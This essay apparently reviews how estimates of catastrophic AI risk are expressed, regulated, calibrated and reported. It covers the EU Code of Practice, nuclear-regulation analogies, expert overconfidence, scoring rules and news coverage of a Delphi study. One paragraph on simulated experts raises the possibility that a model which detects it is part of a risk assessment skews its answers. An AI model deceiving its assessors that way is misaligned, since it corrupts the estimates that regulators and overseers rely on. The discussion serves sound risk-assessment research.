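In its 2021 report, for example, the IPCC judged it very likely that the Atlantic overturning circulation would weaken this century. It had only medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, and it gave no probability for a collapse. This approach let the IPCC express a judgment about a possible catastrophe without having to give a number it didn't believe.

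"Medium confidence" has no agreed numerical value, so a regulator can't multiply it, average it or compare it with 1 in 10,000. The IPCC does assign numerical ranges to its likelihood words, but other bodies use different ranges. EFSA's "likely" means 66% to 90%. Both scales are also too coarse at the low end for the risks in question here, since they put everything from zero to 1 in 100 in a single category. Readers may also not interpret the words as intended.

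### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's rules for AI allow nearly all of these formats. Under Measure 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice for the most advanced models, companies that sign up estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative" and may be expressed as a "risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution, or in other adequate ...".

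The measure has three examples:

- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a matrix in words, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high"
- a matrix in numbers, with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros

The only numerical example is therefore a pair of ranges, with no indication of whether the percentages are a credible interval, the ends of a credal set or a fixed band. The words have no defined numerical meaning, unlike the IPCC's. In the running case, a company could apparently report "unlikely", "0.0006% to 0.06%" or a full curve. A regulator could compare the range or the curve with a tolerance of 0.01%, but not the word "unlikely".

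The requirements are more specific for forecasts of when a company will reach its next risk tier. The company may give these as time ranges or probability distributions, and must justify them by explaining its assumptions and uncertainties.

An estimate of risk also has a limited role in the final decision. Under Measure 4.1, companies sort each risk into tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", and may add risk estimates or other metrics. For the risks that the Code singles out, which include cyberattacks and loss of control, companies can't replace these tiers with another criterion. A company could therefore add "mean yearly risk below 1 in 10,000" to a capability tier, but couldn't use it alone. The Code sets no such number, and each company has to choose and justify its own criteria.

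### A margin of unstated size

The Code deals with uncertainty mainly by requiring companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate" and allow for improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment, errors in the assessment (perhaps because testers failed to bring out everything the model can do), and safeguards that fail or are circumvented. Companies must describe the margin in their report to the EU's AI Office, along with the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

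These are sensible concerns, and most of them are missing from the distributions that AI risk models produce. The Code even suggests considering the historical accuracy of similar assessments. But it doesn't specify the size of the margin or which figure it applies to. A company that adds a margin to its median could therefore have a looser test than one that uses the mean with no margin. In the running case, the median would still pass with a margin of 1.5, while the mean fails without any margin.

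The NRC's rules avoid most of this confusion by using the mean to account for uncertainty about the inputs and having the operator test other models and missing scenarios separately. A company could do the same under the Code by reporting the mean and reserving its margin for whatever the distribution leaves out. Measures 3.4 and 4.1 allow this but don't require it.

### American laws and company practice

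The American laws are even less specific. Jackson and colleagues say that California's SB 53, the EU AI Act and the voluntary commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 all leave the details of risk assessment largely undefined. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to a catastrophe. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act specifies a mean, median, percentile or other statistic that must stay below a limit, and a developer can comply with a framework that contains no numbers.

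AI companies mostly wrote their frameworks in terms of capability levels. In 2025, OpenAI's framework had "High" and "Critical" capability levels, Google DeepMind's had "critical capability levels", and Anthropic tied its safeguards to similar thresholds. Anthropic's October 2025 report on sabotage risk called the risk very low but not completely negligible, which one reader could take to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million.

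When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had passed the relevant threshold for help with weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In effect, both companies judged by the upper end of an interval that they never wrote down. This is cautious, but outsiders can't check it, because they don't know how small a possibility each company would ignore.

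*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds more generally that emerging safety practices for frontier AI are often inconsistent with established risk management. This is partly because most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose systems.

### What carries over to AI

The easiest practice to borrow is specifying the statistic together with the limit, which requires neither better data nor agreement about which statistic is best. The NRC's combination of limits would also help with the baseline problem. The ten AI releases that each add 0.5 in 10,000 couldn't all pass if the regulator also capped the total at 1 in 10,000, as the NRC does for all but the smallest increases.

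Capability thresholds resemble the nuclear practice too. The NRC usually limits core damage and large releases instead of making operators calculate deaths. These events come earlier in an accident and are less uncertain, just as a capability is easier to measure than a catastrophe. But the NRC derived its limits from the safety goals, so core damage has a known place in the calculation of deaths. An AI capability threshold isn't linked to a tolerable level of risk in this way unless someone builds a risk model that connects them.

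The sensitivity tests are harder to apply to AI. The NRC can limit them to alternatives that the technical community broadly accepts, but AI risk modellers have no consensus on methods. Requiring a company to test only accepted alternatives may leave it with nothing to test, but if it has to test every proposed model, at least one will almost certainly put the risk above the limit.

Jackson and colleagues give a more basic reason why nuclear methods fit AI poorly. Those methods assume that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, and a general-purpose model has no such bounded list. Reactors also have pumps and valves with long failure records. In 1983 the NRC left sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material out of its safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. Most AI risk models deal with deliberate misuse, which is the kind of risk the NRC left out.

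The blurry boundaries depend on a regulator who can exercise judgment. Under the Code, the company decides whether its own risk is acceptable and reports its reasons. This is closer to self-approval, for which the NRC insists on firm limits. The AI Office would need enough experts to challenge the company's reasons. When the Commission published the Code, the chairs who had drafted this chapter supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

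When uncertainty is high, the NRC also expects operators to introduce a change slowly and monitor the results, so they notice any deterioration long before it endangers the public. AI companies can do something similar by giving access to vetted users first, which the Code lists as a possible safeguard. This works for harms that give some warning, such as a gradual rise in attempted fraud. It works much less well for a catastrophe that could happen on the first attempt, or for a model whose parameters anyone can download, since the company can't recall the copies.

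## Whether experts' ranges deserve trust

A regulator who relies on a mean, a 95th percentile or an upper bound is trusting experts to judge how much they don't know. Researchers can test that skill on questions whose answers later become known. Well-calibrated experts give 90% ranges that contain the truth 90% of the time, but most people's ranges are too narrow.

### How often ranges contain the truth

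In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010), Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues asked health experts and ecologists to predict quantities such as rates of infectious disease. In the usual procedure, the expert is assigned a confidence level, such as 80%, and gives a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess. In the four-question version, which the IDEA protocol uses, the expert chooses the range first and then rates their confidence in it. The 80% ranges contained the truth 52% of the time with the usual procedure and 68% of the time with the four questions, which reduced overconfidence from 28 percentage points to 12.

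Analysts have to stretch or shrink the four-question ranges to a common confidence level. If an expert is 70% confident in a range of 20% to 60%, a bell curve gives a 90% range of about 8% to 72%. The expert never gave those end points, and another curve would produce different ones.

Assuming a bell curve, the four-question ranges would have needed to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach 80%, and the others about 1.8 times as wide. The next table applies these factors to the running case on a logarithmic scale and treats the panel's median of 6 in 100,000 as correct.

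| How overconfident the panel is | What its "90%" range really holds | Mean yearly risk | Chance that the risk is above 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 90% | 1.6 in 10,000 | 36% |
| Like the experts with four questions | 80% | 3.0 in 10,000 | 39% |
| Like the experts with the usual procedure | 64% | 15 in 10,000 | 42% |

Overconfidence hardly affects the exceedance probability here, because the tolerance is close to the median. But it can make the mean, which a panel should report according to the total-probability argument, too low by a factor of nine. Forecasters of AI catastrophes may be even more overconfident than disease experts, because they have no records to learn from.

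The closest measurement for AI comes from simulated experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had them predict how often an AI agent would succeed on a test of hacking skill, given the results of other agents. Panels running on the two strongest models missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Yet across the panels, the simulated experts' ranges contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz had asked for plausible ranges without fixing a confidence level, and they warn against reading them as calibrated intervals. A modeller who treated them as 90% ranges would have understated the uncertainty, despite good central estimates.

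### The cost of rounding

Although experts are bad at judging their own uncertainty, the exact figures they give can still contain useful information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, rounded them to coarser categories, including verbal ones recommended to intelligence analysts, and scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the result didn't depend on extreme probabilities.

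An idealised case shows roughly how much rounding worsens a forecaster's score. When the right probability is $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$, the expected Brier score rises by $(p-q)^2$. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100% has an average score of 0.167. Rounding to the midpoints of seven equal categories adds 0.0017, or 1%, and rounding to three adds 0.0093, or nearly 6%. The relative loss is greater for a forecaster who can confidently rule things out. If the right probability is 2% and the forecaster has to round it to 7%, the expected score gets about 13% worse.

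None of this shows whether experts can distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000. Tournament questions need some surprising outcomes for scoring to be useful, so they are mostly about events of ordinary likelihood. Even for rare events, the Brier score would barely reflect such a difference. If the right probability is 16 in 100,000, reporting 6 in 100,000 worsens the expected score by one hundred-millionth of a point.

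Seven equal categories would still be useless for such risks, because the lowest runs from zero to 14%. Bands that each cover a factor of ten, like those of Wisakanto and colleagues, lose much less information. If a risk tolerance falls on the edge of a band, they still show whether an estimate meets it. But with a tolerance of 2 in 10,000, the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would include both estimates that meet the tolerance and estimates that exceed it.

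### Human and simulated experts

Nobody knows the true values for the ransomware scenario that SaferAI's nine human experts assessed, so Murray and colleagues could test only whether the ranges were consistent. They reasoned that an expert who is far from the group's average should usually be less certain, and so give a wider range. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's mean averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. An expert with a correlation near zero gives ranges about as wide when they agree with the group as when they don't. That suggests the widths are a poor guide to the expert's uncertainty, although an expert who disagrees with the group could still be right.

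Some answers also suggested lapses of attention. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimates for every level of AI capability. Experts had to make 50 estimates in each round, so such lapses are not very surprising.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%. These differences compound when the model multiplies its factors, and in some cases the humans' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

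The difference in ranges is more worrying. The tails of the human experts' distribution grew heavier with AI capability, but the simulated experts' tails followed no clear pattern and were thinnest for the AI of autumn 2025. The simulated experts' estimates also differed from each other less than the humans' did. This happened even though Murray and colleagues warn the language model, in the prompt they published with their method, that it has historically been overconfident. Eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios rely on simulated experts, so their upper tails are probably too thin, which would make their means too low.

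Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with other language models and traced one gap to the wording of a question. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, one panel's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every capability level. The other panel's were still 1.7 times too high at the top level. Some of SaferAI's 70% gap could have a similar cause, though its simulated experts ran on a different model.

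Discussion made the simulated panels look more certain than they were. Estimates from different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, but by only 0.5 after the personas saw a summary of each other's arguments. Estimates from the same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by disagreement between models, rather than by the final-round spread.

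Agreement with humans is also a weak standard. In an earlier SaferAI study about malware, two panels of human experts differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, and one simulated panel was closer to the first human panel than the second human panel was. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the systems making the estimates are built in the same way as the systems being assessed. A model that detects that it is part of a risk assessment might even have an incentive to skew its answers.

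### Three falsified estimates

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI relied on a cybersecurity expert to review their baseline estimates. To test whether the review would catch mistakes, they changed three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent everything to the reviewer, who objected to all three changed probabilities.

| Step of the attack | Original estimate and range | Falsified version | Reviewer's response |
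|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's machines | 50% (20% to 90%) | 85% (60% to 95%) | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% (40% to 80%) |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25% to 90%) | 90% (50% to 98%) | A little high too |
| Collecting files | 90% (75% to 95%) | 25% (10% to 40%) | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

A reviewer who picked three of the twelve at random would have had a 1 in 220 chance of choosing exactly these three. But the team had warned the reviewer that some values might be false. It also doesn't report how many of the other nine drew objections, and a reviewer who objected to everything would have caught all three. The changes were also large, and two of them drew only mild criticism.

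The check supports the best guesses more than the ranges. For the first step, the reviewer's 60% was much closer to the original 50% than to the false 85%, but the reviewer's range was 40 points wide and the original range was 70 points wide. Nothing in the experiment shows which of the two people judged the uncertainty correctly.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting what they believe. Suppose you think an event has a 30% chance. If your penalty were simply the distance between your forecast $q$ and the outcome (1 or 0), you would expect a penalty of

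$$0.3(1-q) + 0.7q = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

This is lowest at $q = 0$, so the rule would reward you for calling the event impossible. The Brier score squares the distance instead, so your expected penalty is lowest when you give your real answer, 30%.

Ranges also have a proper score, provided that someone later measures the quantity. For a 90% range, the penalty is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside it. If you put next year's cybercrime losses between $25 billion and $35 billion, your penalty is 10 if the losses fall in that range and 70 if they come to $38 billion. Your expected penalty is lowest if you give your 5th and 95th percentiles, because the penalty for width discourages a wider range and the penalty for misses discourages a narrower one.

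Checking an expert's range for the probability of an event requires repeated trials, because one outcome never reveals the true rate. If volunteers attempt one step of a simulated attack 100 times and succeed 35 times, an expert whose 90% range for that step's success rate was 5% to 15% was almost certainly wrong.

Credal intervals are even harder to score. Panel B puts the chance of an order getting past a supplier's screening between 10% and 40%, so it has no single probability to report. If it has to give one number $q$ for a Brier score, its expected penalty under a probability $p$ is $q^2 + p(1-2q)$. For any $q$ below 50%, this penalty is highest at $p = 40\%$, where reporting $q = 40\%$ minimizes it. A cautious Panel B, trying to minimize its worst-case expected penalty, would therefore report 40% and omit its lower bound of 10%.

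Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no scoring rule that gives a single real number can be strictly proper for interval forecasts. This rules out, for example, extending the Brier score by giving the report "10% to 40%" one penalty if the event happens and another if it doesn't.

If the penalties for reporting the interval are 0.5 and 0.2, Panel B has no reason to report it, because reporting 35% has lower penalties in both cases, about 0.42 and 0.12. If the interval's penalties are 0.3 and 0.05, no single number does as well in both cases. But someone who firmly believes 25% can then expect a penalty of 0.11 for reporting the interval and 0.19 for reporting 25%, so that person does better by pretending to know less. With any choice of penalties, either some single number does at least as well as the interval in both cases, or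 someone with a precise probability has an incentive to report the interval instead.

Seidenfeld and colleagues' solution is a score with more than one part, in which a later part counts only if the earlier ones are tied. It is strictly proper only for forecasters who use a particular decision rule, such as Γ-maximin, which judges each option by its worst case. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, also tie the score to a specific decision problem. They find that being well calibrated and scoring well, which go together for precise forecasts, do not always go together for imprecise ones.

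*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) makes the decision-maker part of the procedure. A regulator first tells the panel how it will turn the interval into a single number, and chooses among several methods at random. If the regulator is equally likely to use the top or the bottom, and Panel B judges its score by whichever end is in use, Panel B does best by reporting 40% as the top and 10% as the bottom. This gets around the impossibility result, but the panel has to adopt the regulator's way of settling the panel's indecision. Like every other rule, the procedure also needs outcomes to score.

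### How widely AI forecasts vary

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a monthly survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and the public about the future of AI. It attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between people. A distribution built only from different people's best guesses, like the one in Bates's essay, would leave out each person's own uncertainty.

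Experts can disagree very widely. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The forecast for 2027 was 10%, but for 2040 the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 30% to 81%.

Some earlier forecasts of AI progress proved too low. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters gave probabilities for how well language models would do on three tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities forecasters gave to the actual results.

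| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If the three results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 740 chance of all three, and the experts' about 1 in 43. They weren't independent, because anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have been wrong all three times, so the three misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than they seem. The same kind of shared error makes a chain of attack steps riskier than it looks. Over all 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate, so the record gives little reason to prefer one group's estimates of catastrophe.

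Forecasts of serious harm can be hard to reconcile. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that the 272 experts in the Delphi study on AI risks put 18 of 24 risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. Catastrophe includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. If they always occurred together, it could be little more than 10%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The questions differ enough that both groups could be right, but a reader who saw only one result would get a very different impression of the next five years than a reader who saw only the other.

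### What could test the ranges

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is an impractical way to test experts' estimates, even when the probabilities are fairly high. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain skills. It would take about 190 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by ten to one.

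Ordinary quantities are much more useful for testing experts' ranges. If a panel gives 90% ranges for 20 unrelated quantities that will later be measured, we should expect about 18 of the ranges to contain the true value. A well-calibrated panel would get 15 or fewer right only 4% of the time, while a panel whose ranges contain the true value 70% of the time would do so about three times in four. LEAP's median expert expects the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid case, the experts see a one in four chance of $93 billion or more. We will be able to check these forecasts, but somebody first has to decide which case came true.

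Modellers can also check individual parts of a risk model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a model's estimates with the results of randomised trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such trials begin, which would stop anyone from adjusting the range afterwards. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, ransomware attacks that both steal and encrypt data will rise substantially. Companies that track cybercrime should be able to detect a rise of that size. Attributing it to AI would be harder, because AI capabilities, defences and criminal habits all change at the same time.

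In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues look for earlier events that should change people's minds about risks decades away. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions about such events. Suppose an expert gives human extinction from AI a 5% chance, and says this would rise to 17% if some warning sign appeared by 2030 and fall to 2% otherwise. These figures are consistent only if the expert gives the warning sign a 20% chance. In 2030, everyone can see whether the sign appeared and whether the expert changed their estimate as they said they would. That tests the expert's consistency and their forecast of the sign, but the 17% and the 2% remain judgments.

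*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the organisers of the 2022 tournament plan to compare each person's accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, to see whether people who do well in the short run also do well later. The organisers are also testing whether skill at predicting other people's forecasts is an early sign of reliability. This skill can be measured immediately, but people who share a mistake can still predict one another's forecasts perfectly.

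## What readers infer from a number, a range or a curve

Most people who come across an estimate of AI risk see only the figure and can't check how well calibrated the experts are. Some critics think the figure itself misleads them by suggesting false precision. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where they call subjective probabilities of extinction "feelings dressed up as numbers" and argue that the numbers carry authority without a basis for it.

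Most of their argument is about forecasters. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, and scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the frequency of small impacts. There are no similar past events or comparable theory for extinction from AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard any probability for it as a guess. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, even after months of trying to persuade each other. Track records wouldn't settle the matter, because by the essay's calculation it would take about a trillion forecasts, scored with the Brier score, to expose a forecaster who never goes below 1% but is otherwise perfect.

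The claim about readers is separate, and an experiment could test it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are strongly biased towards treating a numerical risk estimate as more valid than a verbal one, because numbers usually come from a proper method. A researcher could tell one group that experts see "a 10% risk" and another that experts see "a serious risk", explain to both where the estimate came from, and ask how well founded it seems. If both groups gave the same answers, this part of the criticism would be wrong, although the estimate would still be a guess.

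Narayanan and Kapoor also think people turn the numbers back into vague impressions. Their example is Lina Khan, who, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. If they are right about both effects, readers can find a number impressive but learn little from it.

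### How much trust a range costs

Experts often leave out their uncertainty because they fear that stating it will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

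In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the estimate with a written warning that it was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the warning. The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance.

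The next table pools the four online experiments. It gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with the bare estimate.

| | Range added | Sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

An effect of 0.15 is small. If you picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the bare estimate would trust it more about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the range had no effect. With the sentence instead of the range, the figure is 65%.

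These results partly support the criticism that single numbers convey false precision. Readers thought a number was more certain when it appeared without its range, so leaving out the range does mislead them. But leaving it out makes readers trust the author only very slightly more. The experiments can't show whether a number is more convincing than words alone, because every version contained a number.

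The field experiment gave similar results. BBC readers saw an unemployment rate of "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%", or the estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain and had no significant effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians. Adding only the word "estimated" had no clear effect, and it had also failed to convey uncertainty in an online experiment. If a panel only calls its 6 in 100,000 "an estimate", readers probably won't learn how unsure the panel is.

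Readers' trust also depends on whether the range comes with a best estimate. In an experiment with about 1,200 people, those who read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, trusted the number about as much as people who saw no range. Trust was about half a point lower among people who saw the range without the 116,000. This is awkward for supporters of imprecise probabilities, because a panel with only a credal interval has no best estimate to report. But the result comes from a single experiment. Another format that reduced trust in that experiment, the estimate followed by "±99,000", had no significant effect when the team tested a similar version in the next one.

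Readers also give words different meanings. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, cite a large body of research, much of it by David Budescu's group, in which people often misunderstood the IPCC's likelihood words. In the group's study of 24 countries, readers tended to place the words closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word reduced the error. The EU Code doesn't require companies to define a word like "unlikely" in their reports, so readers of those reports have even less guidance.

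### Wide ranges look less certain

A forecast of 1.1 °C to 6.4 °C of warming is more likely to be right than one of 2.2 °C to 5.4 °C, because it includes every value in the narrower range. In five experiments, Løhre and colleagues showed 923 students and online workers forecasts like these, attributed to different teams of climate scientists. Most people thought the narrow range conveyed more certainty, which is reasonable, since a team that knows more can be more precise. But even when asked which forecast was more likely to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide one.

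In a sixth experiment, the team explained both ways of thinking to 105 students in Oslo. The students still found it more natural to associate a wide range with uncertainty, although the difference was on average less than half a point on a seven-point scale. In one of the earlier experiments, participants also thought the narrow range reflected more expertise.

This could tempt Panel A to print its 50% interval for the laboratory supplier's screening, roughly 17% to 29%, instead of its 90% interval of 10% to 40%. Readers would probably think the panel more expert, although it would know no more. Stating whether the range is a 50% or a 90% interval should help readers avoid this mistake. Løhre and colleagues cite a later study in which most people judged a wide range with a 90% probability to be more certain than a narrow one with a 50% probability.

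A range's width seems to matter less when readers have nothing to compare it with. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure, and this didn't significantly change how uncertain readers found the figure. Each of their readers saw only one range, whereas Løhre's participants saw at least two. Someone who sees "6 in a million to 6 in 10,000" on its own might therefore not realise how little the panel knows. It would probably help to add that the top of the range is a hundred times the bottom.

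### The curve that readers imagine

People who see only a range have to decide for themselves which values in it are likely. In three studies, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015, *At Home on the Range?*) found that readers do this in very different ways. Readers were more likely to imagine something like a bell curve if they were better with numbers or if they also saw a best estimate. Simple graphics made readers' imagined curves more alike. The results were similar whether the range was for an outcome or for a probability, which suggests they may also apply to elicited probabilities.

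*Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, by contrast, reports that highly numerate participants made more accurate estimates overall but were more prone to treat all values in the range as about equally likely. Even skilled readers may therefore not infer the intended distribution from a range alone.

In the running case, a reader who knows only the ends of the range would overestimate the chance that the risk exceeds the tolerance of 1 in 10,000. The panel's lognormal distribution puts that chance at 36%. A reader who treats every value in the range as equally likely would put it at 84%, and one who imagines an ordinary bell curve would put it at almost 90%. Both readers assume that the median is at the centre of the range, about 3 in 10,000, which is five times the panel's median of 6 in 100,000. Printing the panel's median would show them that half of the probability lies in the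 bottom tenth of the range.

A credal interval, such as Panel B's "between 10% and 40%", has no distribution inside it, so any curve a reader imagines for it is wrong. The experiments on imagined curves rest on the assumption that a range does have a distribution, and they don't show whether readers would accept an explicit statement that it has none.

When given a range, readers also imagine a distribution that suits them. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motives and worldviews affected which values in an ambiguous range they considered likely. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for numeracy and intelligence, but it weakened when they made the correct interpretation clear. In the running case, an AI developer might focus on 6 in a million and a campaigner on 6 in 10,000, and both could quote the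 panel accurately.

Van der Bles and colleagues found no such effect in their experiment on migration figures. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less, but adding a range affected their trust in the same way as everyone else's. The two results are compatible, because people can trust a range equally and still disagree about where in it the true value lies.

### One expert study in the news

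*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Delphi study with 272 experts, is an example of how estimates can change when other people report them. For each risk, it gives the experts' average probability of a catastrophe by 2030. The average was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, which could cause mass harm through misuse or accident, and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, both averages fell to 12%.

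The University of Queensland, whose researchers helped run the study, simplified the result in its press release. Three news articles followed within a week in July: Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) and *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), and International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026).

| Where | What readers were told | What the study found |
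|---|---|---|
| University of Queensland | At least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI | At least 10% for each of 18 separate risks |
| Axios, 24 July | A 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" from weapons | 12% for each, but the two risks overlap |
| Axios, 27 July | A one-in-five chance that AI will acquire "dangerous weapons capabilities" or do harm on a scale that might cost millions of lives | About 21% for catastrophic harm from each of two risks, where $100 billion in losses counts even if nobody dies |
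| International Business Times, 29 July | "One in five" scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities | An average probability of 21.5% |

The last error is the most serious. If one in five scientists thinks that something could happen, readers will assume that the other four think it couldn't, but an average of 21.5% is compatible with every expert considering a catastrophe possible. The mistake is only in the headline, since the article's opening sentence correctly gives a 20% chance. The article cites Axios, so the mistake may have started with Axios' phrase "one-in-five chance".

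The university's statement is true in the sense that if one risk has a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower. But readers will probably take 10% as the experts' estimate for AI as a whole, which the study never asked for. The researchers note in a footnote that they did not assess this joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

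Another footnote describes the averages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and the 10% as a reference level, not an objective threshold. But the first Axios article told readers that "the experts aren't hedging". It was about engineered pathogens, but its 12% figures also cover other harms, such as cyberattacks.

### How MIT displays the distributions

The paper averages the experts' distributions over five levels of harm and draws them as a ridgeline plot, with one curve per risk, stacked vertically. The plot has one panel for business as usual and another for cost-effective mitigation, and lines mark the average probability of catastrophe. The curves show readers that the experts also gave a lot of weight to moderate harm, which "21.5%" alone doesn't show. MIT's web page for the public, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents the "18 of 24"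 result first and the curves further down.

The curves show how severe the harm might be. A reader used to second-order distributions could easily take a wide curve to mean that the experts were unsure of the 21.5%, but the plot contains no information about that. It also doesn't show how much they disagreed. An average of 21.5% could mean that all the experts gave 21.5%, or that a fifth of them gave 90% and the rest gave 4.4%. According to the paper, they disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

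The paper's table adds a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the 21.5% average, which shows roughly how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so an interval of that width implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 14 to 31 percentage points. The interval could create false precision if readers conclude that the true risk is probably between 17% and 26%, because it shows only that the average is fairly stable.

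### From "more than 10%" to "could"

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI that drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, and Axios suggests that people outside AI labs hear such a figure as a safety alarm, while inside a lab it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

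That is a journalist's observation, not a measurement of readers' views. If it is right, the public's reaction isn't clearly a mistake. By the total-probability argument, a very uncertain estimate of 10% should count as much as a well-established one in a single decision made now, though new evidence could change the uncertain estimate much more.

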